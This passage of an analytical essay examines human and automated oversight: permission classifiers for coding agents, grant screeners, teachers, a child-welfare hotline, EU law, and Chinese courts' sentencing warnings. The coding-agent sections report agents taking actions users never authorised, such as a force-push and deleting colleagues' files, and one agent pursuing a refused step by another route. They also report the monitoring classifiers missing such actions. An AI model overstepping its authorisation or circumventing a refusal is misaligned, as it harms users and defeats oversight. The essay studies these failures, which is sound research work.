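The study has other limits. Anthropic designed it, sells the product, and used it to justify a decision that makes the product more convenient. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment on code that wasn't theirs, and they had nothing to lose from a disaster. A developer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. People do better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants without a software background let through 40% of overreaching actions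 when they approved each action from a plain description, compared with the testers' 86%.

The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which favours a classifier with a long list of dangerous things to block. The classifier may not do as well when the danger depends on what the user meant.

The study also compares the classifier with habitual review. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. But reviewing every action that carefully is hard. Suppose a user catches 95% of commands like these when they read the prompt properly and none when they click without reading. To match the classifier's 89%, they would have to read about 94% of all prompts properly, session after session. On the same assumptions, the testers read about one prompt in seven properly.

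Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and automatic flags may not pick out the same kinds of session in each.

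### Why the click is the wrong target

Suppose a developer trained a model on Claude Code's log of permission prompts to predict users' verdicts. A model that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time and would never stop anything. A model that predicted every verdict perfectly would hardly be safer. On the planted commands, it would have repeated all 910 of the testers' approvals and let 86% of the commands run.

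Anthropic's classifier predicts very poorly what people will click, and it protects them because its decisions differ from the ones they would have made. On the planted commands, it agreed with the tester in only 247 of 1,053 cases (137 joint refusals and 110 joint approvals), or 23%. Always approving would have agreed in 86%.

A company therefore needs to measure convenience and safety separately. Trębacz and colleagues measure convenience by how often Auto-review approves requests that OpenAI's staff had themselves approved, which was 99.1% of the time. They measure safety by how often it refuses requests in constructed cases where an agent oversteps, which was 90.3% of the time. A model that approved everything would score 100% for convenience and 0% for safety.

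The better target is what the user authorised, or what they would want on reflection, but these can differ. Someone might, on reflection, be happy with a deletion they never authorised, or regret one they plainly did authorise. The first case matters more here. A prediction that the user would be happy is not consent, just as a surgeon can't substitute a prediction for consent when the patient is awake and can be asked. Anthropic's instructions follow the same principle and block actions the user hasn't authorised. This causes some unnecessary blocks, which seems reasonable when the action can't be undone.

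Past approvals are also poor evidence of what someone wants in the future. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners make these decisions and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learns preferences from the log would have the same problem as with the unexamined loans, but here approvals may outnumber refusals by 30 to one.

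### Misreading what the user agreed to

Anthropic's engineers collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions and that the employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), according to Anthropic's March article. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The collection also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to catch.

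The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about what the first has flagged.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Most of the final misses were therefore actions that the quick stage had flagged and the careful stage then allowed. The careful stage's additional reasoning removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also led the stage to allow some actions that the user had never agreed to.

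In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a project), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next. The article calls this "approval-shaped evidence". The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

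Two outside tests focused on this weakness. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but didn't spell out how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, and 70% of those that the classifier reviewed. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose.

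In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code the same requests (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (work items) but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the permission checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

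| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 54% (13 of 24) | 93% (78 of 84) | 80% (28 of 35) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved once the scope was stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked once the scope was stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The percentages don't rank the products fairly, because each checker judged its own agent's actions and Codex's agent attempted far more that were out of scope. The comparison within each column matters more. Before the scope was stated, the checkers blocked some actions, but in this sample none of them blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than authorised ones.

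The checkers missed out-of-scope actions mainly because they lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker couldn't have worked them out from the conversation. Yang and colleagues also tested whether stronger models from the same companies would do better. They missed slightly more for Codex (82 of 84, against 77 on a rerun with the usual model) and for Qwen Code (26 of 35, against 25). Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict at the second stage, which the product counts as a block.

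These count as errors under Anthropic's own principle that silence doesn't authorise anything, even though nobody had stated a rule. On that principle, the classifier should have blocked the deletion of files whose ownership was unclear. Asking whose files the user meant would have been better still, but auto mode's documentation says that the mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

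Even a better model can't supply the user's decision about how far the agent may go, which is judgement in the economists' sense. A yes-or-no prompt that shows a raw command is a poor way to obtain that decision. A sentence about scope at the start works much better, and it guides both the agent and the checker. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. Real users will leave things out, and nobody has measured how many clarifying questions it would take to make up for that.

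Stating the scope didn't remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually citing small or reversible effects. This could be reasonable for a reviewer meant to prevent disasters, but an agent acting on the user's authority shouldn't delete a colleague's files without consent, even if there are only a few.

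### How practitioners handle the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, about 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

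These people ration their attention much as Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%).

That is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who mostly approved the kind of commands that practitioners say they examine. Part of the difference must come from the setting, because the practitioners were describing their own projects and the testers had nothing to lose. People probably also overestimate their own vigilance. In the same survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at more length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

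The interviews also show why a record of permissions is a bad guide to intentions. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked for a change to a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which the developer hadn't wanted. It never exceeded its permissions, so no prompt would have appeared. Auto mode can miss unwanted edits in the same way, because edits within the project folder normally skip the classifier by design. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect and reverse these edits later.

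Refusals can be as ambiguous as approvals. Another interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this was what a helpful agent should do or whether it defeated the purpose of the refusals. "No" might mean that the agent shouldn't run this command, or that it should give up the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say which they mean. After a refusal, Codex by default tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means.

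### Decisions that stay with the person

Guidance on AI agents has begun to reflect the fact that nobody can approve every step of a long task. The principle replacing step-by-step approval is that people should make proper decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers can then relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This seems right if the proof is sound, but the planted commands show that even a 97% approval rate may be weak evidence of reliability.

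Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much work auto-review removes with an example of 10,000 actions in Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses seven. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. In practice, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than before. At 30 seconds of careful reading per prompt, the user's reading time in the example would fall from six hours to a minute and a half.

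Someone with only three decisions to make can consider each one carefully, but most of the actions flagged for them may be harmless. Suppose that one action in 1,000 oversteps what the user authorised. With the error rates that Anthropic reported in March, auto mode would block about eight of the ten overreaching actions in 10,000, and wrongly block about 40 others. The agent recovers from most blocks without help. If the blocks that reach the user include the same proportion of mistakes, about five in six will be of harmless actions, and the user could go back to approving them by habit.

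Interrupting an agent while it works differs from answering a permission prompt because the person decides to step in without being asked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. These interventions are usually decisive because the person bases them on watching the work and they take effect at once. But they require someone to be watching, and companies promote the new modes partly because people can leave agents running for hours.

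*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often a model reviewer that users had little or no control over. Auto mode and Auto-review now let users and companies adjust their policies, which helps with known risks. Willison prefers sandboxes because they set a fixed limit on what the agent can reach, without relying on a model to interpret anyone's wishes.

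Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who relies on auto mode for everything else will mostly hear about the actions the classifier refused. Actions it wrongly approved run without a prompt, and the user may find out about them only through the damage they cause.

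## Screeners and teachers who see the machine's verdict first

A programmer answering a permission prompt sees a proposed action but usually no second opinion on it. In many offices, a reviewer sees the machine's verdict as soon as they open a case, and can accept or change it. How much the reviewer adds depends on how far that verdict shapes their own.

### Screening health innovations

MIT Solve, a programme that funds start-ups with a social purpose, had over 2,200 applicants in 2024. Its staff normally reject about half before outside judges read any applications. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this first round, led from Harvard Business School.

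An application must meet five criteria. The staff consider three of them objective: there is at least a prototype, it addresses the challenge question, and it relies on technology. They consider the other two subjective: the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The researchers showed GPT-4 examples of the staff's decisions from the year before, then asked it how likely each new application was to meet each criterion. Its output was therefore closest to a forecast of how peers would usually judge the application. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail because the programme wanted to reject more than half of the applications. The AI passed 20 of the 48 applications in the experiment.

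Of the 228 screeners, 72 already worked with MIT Solve and 156 were students or recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's verdicts alone, or the verdicts with a written rationale.

Screeners who couldn't see the AI's verdicts agreed with them 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the verdicts and 75% for those who also saw the rationale. A revised version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), puts the overall effect of AI assistance at 19 percentage points.

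| AI's verdict | Screeners who agreed, no AI shown | Verdict shown | Verdict and rationale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale had no detectable effect on agreement with objective rejections, but it raised agreement with subjective ones by 12 points. Deciding whether an application deserves someone's time means judging its worth, so the rationale had the most influence on the work that the economists' division would leave to people. Experts deferred to the AI's rejections about as much as the students did.

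Moving towards the AI's verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Unaided screeners passed 68% of applications, more than the programme could handle, and someone with two and a half minutes to decide might sensibly let the verdict guide them. A better test is whether screeners advanced the applications that independent experts rated highly, and those who saw only the AI's verdicts did this better than unaided screeners.

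Versions of the paper differ on the effect of rationales, but none finds that adding a rationale improved on the verdict alone. The revised 2025 version reports that both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners. The 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that verdicts alone improved decisions but adding rationales did not, because screeners then rejected more applications that the expert panel would have advanced.

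Mouse-tracking data show that when the AI gave a rationale for an objective rejection, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override it. Lane and colleagues interpret this as a sign of scrutiny, but screeners who already disagreed may just have been looking for support.

Rationales had a similar effect on questions with a known answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy didn't improve, even though participants learned the correct answer after every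 case.

Whether people see a machine's advice may matter more than which way it leans. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people screening résumés without AI chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the researchers supplied biased AI recommendations, the screeners' choices closely followed them, whichever group they favoured.

### Teachers and an unfair grade

Unlike the screeners, the teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) had something close to an answer key. The researchers gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for about half of the teachers, who saw four correct answers, and 2 for the rest, who saw only one. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

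Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and half that an AI grading system had. The researchers had chosen the grade themselves, so the experiment measures how teachers respond to a grade attributed to an AI, not how well any real tool predicts grades.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.58 points away, or about 14% further, if they thought an AI had. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raises the estimated difference to 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the 5 was too generous, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

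The label seems to have mattered less than the grade itself. Teachers could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers, but nearly half of the three-point error remained on average even when the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's. The gap was larger when the 5 was too generous: 1.93 points when it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as an AI's. No group graded the work without seeing a proposed grade, so part of these gaps may reflect the teachers' own marking habits, such as giving credit for effort.

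Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh AI grade stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. That explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, and the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had graded the work. The effect of the AI label on harsh grades looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Schools might well choose such teachers to supervise an AI grader, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

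### Large errors that reviewers leave alone

An overseer is most useful when the machine is badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people intervene more in those cases. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used profiles of American high-school students to predict how they had ranked in a national maths test. Each profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. The machine was a statistical model that forecast this outcome.

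Before each block of five profiles, participants chose between estimates from the model and estimates from another person. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For each profile, the two estimates differed by at most two percentiles. The researchers assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it.

Participants who could adjust the estimates were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones. When they did change a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. This happened whether the estimate came from the model or from a person. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

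A likely reason is that they had no way to recognise the large errors. A model given only a profile will make its largest errors when the profile is misleading, as with a student who looks weak on paper but is very good at maths. The reviewer reads the same profile and is misled too, so the worst estimates can look reasonable. The same may be true of the dangerous commands that both Anthropic's classifier and its testers missed.

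### Overrides at a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home later. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, which made some of the scores incorrect. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

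Other experts have relied on machines too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists AI predictions of what was wrong with patients. The predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In an interview with Krass, Moehring described a similar pattern among fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode predictions that an AI had made with 95% confidence.

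The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person alone or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by AI.

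Differences in what reviewers know probably explain much of the contrast. Hotline staff had heard the caller's allegation, which the tool didn't use, so they had grounds to doubt a score. Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the nine facts the model had used. The MIT Solve screeners had the whole application but little time to read it. The radiologists did improve when they received more background on the patient.

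The Greek teachers are an exception, because they had all the information they needed. But they graded one imaginary student, with nothing at stake, and saw the proposed grade before forming a view. Hotline staff, by contrast, take the call before the score appears, and a mistake can leave a child in danger. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues suspect that whether people form a judgement before or after seeing the machine's output explains some of the conflicting results in criminal justice (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). In one study they cite, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate, and rarely changed their answers.

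Studies of people who trust algorithms too little mostly measure how much weight they give to good advice, whereas studies of automation bias measure how people respond to bad advice. The same person can make both mistakes, ignoring the machine when it is right and following it when it is wrong. Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one problem and worsen the other. They need to distinguish good advice from bad, as the hotline staff did to some extent.

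Prejudice can also influence when people override an algorithm. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that Agudo and colleagues cite, people were more likely to accept a prediction of high risk if the defendant was Black and a prediction of low risk if the defendant was white. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that showing people the algorithm's score widened the racial disparity in some conditions.

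Checking may also become harder to sustain as tools improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that organisations must pay more to motivate overseers when errors are rare. Suppose a proper check takes effort worth $1 and the employer pays only for errors caught. To make checking worthwhile, the employer must pay at least $10 per error if one case in ten contains an error, and at least $1,000 if one in 1,000 does. The hotline's faulty scores may therefore have been easier to guard against than a fault that appears once a year.

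### Why agreement rates can't reveal rubber-stamping

The only figure an organisation has on its reviewers is often their rate of agreement with the machine. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases and gets 10 wrong.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the tool | Tool errors corrected | Correct verdicts spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
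| Overrides 10 cases at random | 90% | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Overrides 10 cases, 8 of them rightly | 90% | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The second and third reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one nearly doubles the number of errors and the other removes more than half of them. The absent reviewer agrees most often, and leaves a number of errors between those two. As with the approval rates for coding agents, high agreement is consistent with both a good predictor and an absent reviewer.

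RisCanvi is a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but these two figures don't show how many of its mistakes they let through. The 18% could still be well above the rate for other prisoners, in which case "high risk" would be a fair description. The officials may also have been right to agree about the prisoners in the lower categories.

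Low agreement with the AI doesn't show that screeners are thinking for themselves either. MIT Solve's screeners disagreed with the AI in a quarter of cases, but the unaided screeners' decisions matched its verdicts only 54% of the time. If every decision were either fully independent or a copy of the AI's verdict, about 46% of the decisions made with a rationale would have to be copies. Screeners agreed least often with the AI's subjective rejections, at 56%, yet those were also where it changed the most verdicts.

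To detect rubber-stamping, an organisation needs to know either what reviewers would have decided on their own or which of the machine's verdicts were wrong. MIT Solve's control group provided the first kind of evidence, and Allegheny's recalculated scores provided the second. An organisation can also get the second kind without waiting for a fault by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers.

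### Green's case against oversight policies

Many laws assume that a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, or that their involvement be meaningful.

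Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies also make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and shift blame from the agencies and vendors who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who was supposed to correct it. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say.

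Sele and Chugunova's experiment supports the point about legitimacy. Participants chose the model over the human source 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and rated their confidence in the results at 48 out of 100, compared with 41. The option to intervene did not improve the predictions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* similarly describes the public as more comfortable with AI when a person is involved.

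This criticism applies most clearly to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the law's distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision even when a human formally makes it. The EU's highest court partly closed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

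### Article 14 and the defence of legal duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring and for grading students.

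The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety laws.

One reply to Green is that oversight fails under conditions that the law can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. This helps explain some of the failures, such as that of Sele and Chugunova's participants, who could change an estimate but lacked the facts. It explains less about the teachers, who had both. Awareness of automation bias may not protect people from it, and Article 14 doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors. A regulator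 could still ask for evidence of how often they catch them, which would bring the Article close to what Green proposes.

A second defence is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a job or a benefit may want a person who can hear their reasons and answer for the result. This is a good argument for giving people access to a human decision-maker, but a weak one for having an official confirm hundreds of scores a day. That official hears nobody's reasons and would be blamed for errors they had little chance of noticing.

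The Allegheny case is the strongest practical defence of keeping human reviewers. Experiments usually measure reviewers' average performance, but an agency may want reviewers mainly for when the machine fails. An agency that had removed its reviewers because they normally added little would have acted on every faulty score. But reviewers are only useful if they stay in practice, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that AI is now doing the work that used to keep them in practice.

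## Chinese courts that warn judges about unusual rulings

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's draft ruling with past rulings in similar cases and alerts the judge if they differ too much. In some of these courts, the software also alerts the judge's superiors. The check is similar to one at the Allegheny hotline, where staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool's score.

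The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes one such system, run by the High People's Court of Jiangsu province. The platform takes in the case file, recommends similar cases and predicts a sentence. It then compares the judge's sentence with the prediction and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if the prediction were 24 months and the threshold 30%, a draft sentence of 36 months would trigger a warning because it is 50% above the prediction.

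The research project *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making) shows one way to make such predictions. The researchers trained a neural network on 460,486 published judgments and flagged cases in which the sentence was far from its prediction. Legal experts then examined two of the flagged cases, which is too few to estimate how often the judge was wrong in such cases.

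Both systems forecast what most judges would decide. Researchers can compare a bail decision with whether the defendant came back to court, but no later event shows what a thief's sentence should have been. The right sentence depends on how much weight to give the harm, the offender's remorse and the need to deter others, which is judgement in the economists' sense. A sentence can therefore be predicted accurately without being just, as Wang (2025) points out in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (on standardising sentences in the age of AI).

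### The case for consistency

People who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences. In China they often haven't, and the legal scholar Jiahui Shi calls the large disparities between judges and regions a chronic disease. Goldberg's models were slightly more accurate than the psychologists because they removed inconsistency, but defendants deserve consistency even when nobody can measure accuracy.

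The software also gives judges more freedom than the system it replaced, because they can go ahead with a ruling after a warning. As The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* explains, judges used to need their superiors' approval before issuing a judgment, which allowed other people to interfere. Reforms between 2014 and 2017 ended this requirement, on the principle that whoever hears a case should decide it and answer for it. Some courts that dropped the approvals early then found that their judges were applying different standards. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, chose comparison with similar cases as the new form of supervision.

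Supervisors benefit from consistency too. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, analysed official documents and found a strong emphasis on following the same procedures in every case. They argue that tighter control over judges, which critics treat as a side effect, may be one of the aims. They read the documents as treating fair procedure mainly as a means to the party-state's own goals, such as social stability.

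The differences between judges may be smaller than Shi's description suggests. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (The Limits of Sentencing Discretion), examined nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on five types of crime, including theft, fraud and robbery. Differences between judges explained 5–11% of the variation in sentences. This can still matter a lot to a defendant. If sentences for an offence have a standard deviation of 12 months and judges account for 10% of the variance, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average adds nearly four months.

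Most of the judges stayed close to the norm. A few departed from it significantly, and even fewer did so for several types of crime. Wu recommends that courts respect the discretion of the majority and concentrate on these few. That seems better targeted than warnings about individual drafts, because one unusual sentence may only mean that the case was unusual, while a judge who is harsher than colleagues over hundreds of comparable cases probably has different standards.

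Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律* (Regional Patterns in Judicial Justice), separated regional differences in the cases from regional differences in how judges treat similar cases. Most of the gap between regions came from legally relevant factors, such as the seriousness of the crimes, and judges' discretion had a limited effect. However, judges in richer regions regarded crimes involving the same amount of money as less harmful. A forecast based on the whole country would make this look like inconsistency, although a theft that is minor in Shenzhen might take a family's savings in a poor county. National rules partly avoid this problem by limiting similar-case searches to rulings from the judge's own province and the Supreme People's Court.

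### National rules and local systems

National policy supports both the judge's independence and the warnings. The Supreme People's Court said in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI must never decide a case in place of a judge, that its results are for reference only, and that users may decline its help. The policy, which is guidance rather than an enforceable regulation, also encourages courts to develop similar-case recommendations and warnings about unusual rulings. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must only assist and that judges alone bear responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

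The right to decline AI assistance may not protect a judge from the warnings. A judge can ignore a list of similar cases, but when an alert goes to a superior, the superior decides whether to use it. The policy classifies similar-case recommendations as part of handling cases and deviation warnings as part of managing the courts.

According to The Diplomat, earlier national rules require judges to search for similar cases before ruling. If a ruling conflicts with one from the same court or a higher court, the court's president and the head of the judge's division should begin a review.

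Practice varies by court. In some places, a judge enters facts such as a drunk driver's blood alcohol level, sees the average sentence in similar cases and is free to disregard it. *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted*, a 2018 announcement by Southeast University, which helped develop Jiangsu's warning system, reports that many local courts in the province were using the system.

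*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement on Faxin, a platform backed by the Supreme People's Court. When a judge's decision differs from the recommendation, the system alerts supervisors. It also keeps a time-stamped record that counts towards the judge's performance review. The parties see only the final judgment, so they can't find out whether a warning changed it.

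In July 2022, the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges who rejected the AI's recommendation had to explain why in writing, a claim that has been widely repeated. Stephen Chen's article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, drew on a journal report by officials at the Supreme People's Court. But the national policy that the court issued five months later contains no such duty, and gives users the right not to use AI at all. Ferrari and colleagues, relying on another article, say that the requirement applies only "in some contexts". *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo's summary of fieldwork and document analysis, reports that judges must justify departures to court leaders before proceeding. Most likely, some courts require this and the 2022 article made it sound like a rule for all of them.

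### How the usual ruling becomes the standard

Suppose a judge thinks a case deserves 36 months and the forecast is 24. Imposing 24 takes no extra work, while imposing 36 may mean writing a justification, facing questions from a superior and having the departure on record at the next performance review. Departing from the forecast is also riskier, because if a higher court overturns the sentence, the judge can point to all the similar cases as a defence only if the sentence followed the forecast.

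Busy judges have the least time to object to a warning. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, according to official figures that Zheng (2026) reports. If they work 2,000 hours a year, they have about 2.7 hours per case, so an hour spent justifying an unusual ruling would take more than a third of that time.

A judge under this pressure, unlike someone with automation bias, may have checked carefully, be sure that the forecast is wrong, and still follow it because this case isn't worth the trouble. The judge keeps formal authority over every sentence, but in practice the forecast determines the sentence whenever the judge doesn't disagree strongly enough to take that trouble.

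Warnings can also improve rulings. One might lead a judge to notice an overlooked previous conviction, and it is reasonable to expect judges to explain an unusual sentence. But a judge who gives the usual sentence in an unusual case gets no warning, even though treating different cases alike is as unfair as treating similar cases differently. The software is also least likely to recognise what makes such a case different if few past judgments mention it, as with Meehl's broken leg.

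The ruling then enters the database used for the next forecast. If the judge settles for 30 months to avoid a warning, the database records 30 months, not the 36 that the judge thought right. If the software uses past sentences to estimate how much variation is normal, the next 36-month draft will look even more unusual. Ferrari and colleagues raise this concern about Faxin, but give no data on whether rulings have converged.

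The loop can also slow changes that every judge wants. Suppose all judges come to believe an offence deserves 12 months instead of 24. Each year's forecast is the previous year's average sentence, and judges give it some weight in their decisions.

| Weight judges give the forecast | Average sentence after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
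| 50% | 18 months | 13.5 months | 12.4 months |
| 90% | 22.8 months | 20.7 months | 19.1 months |

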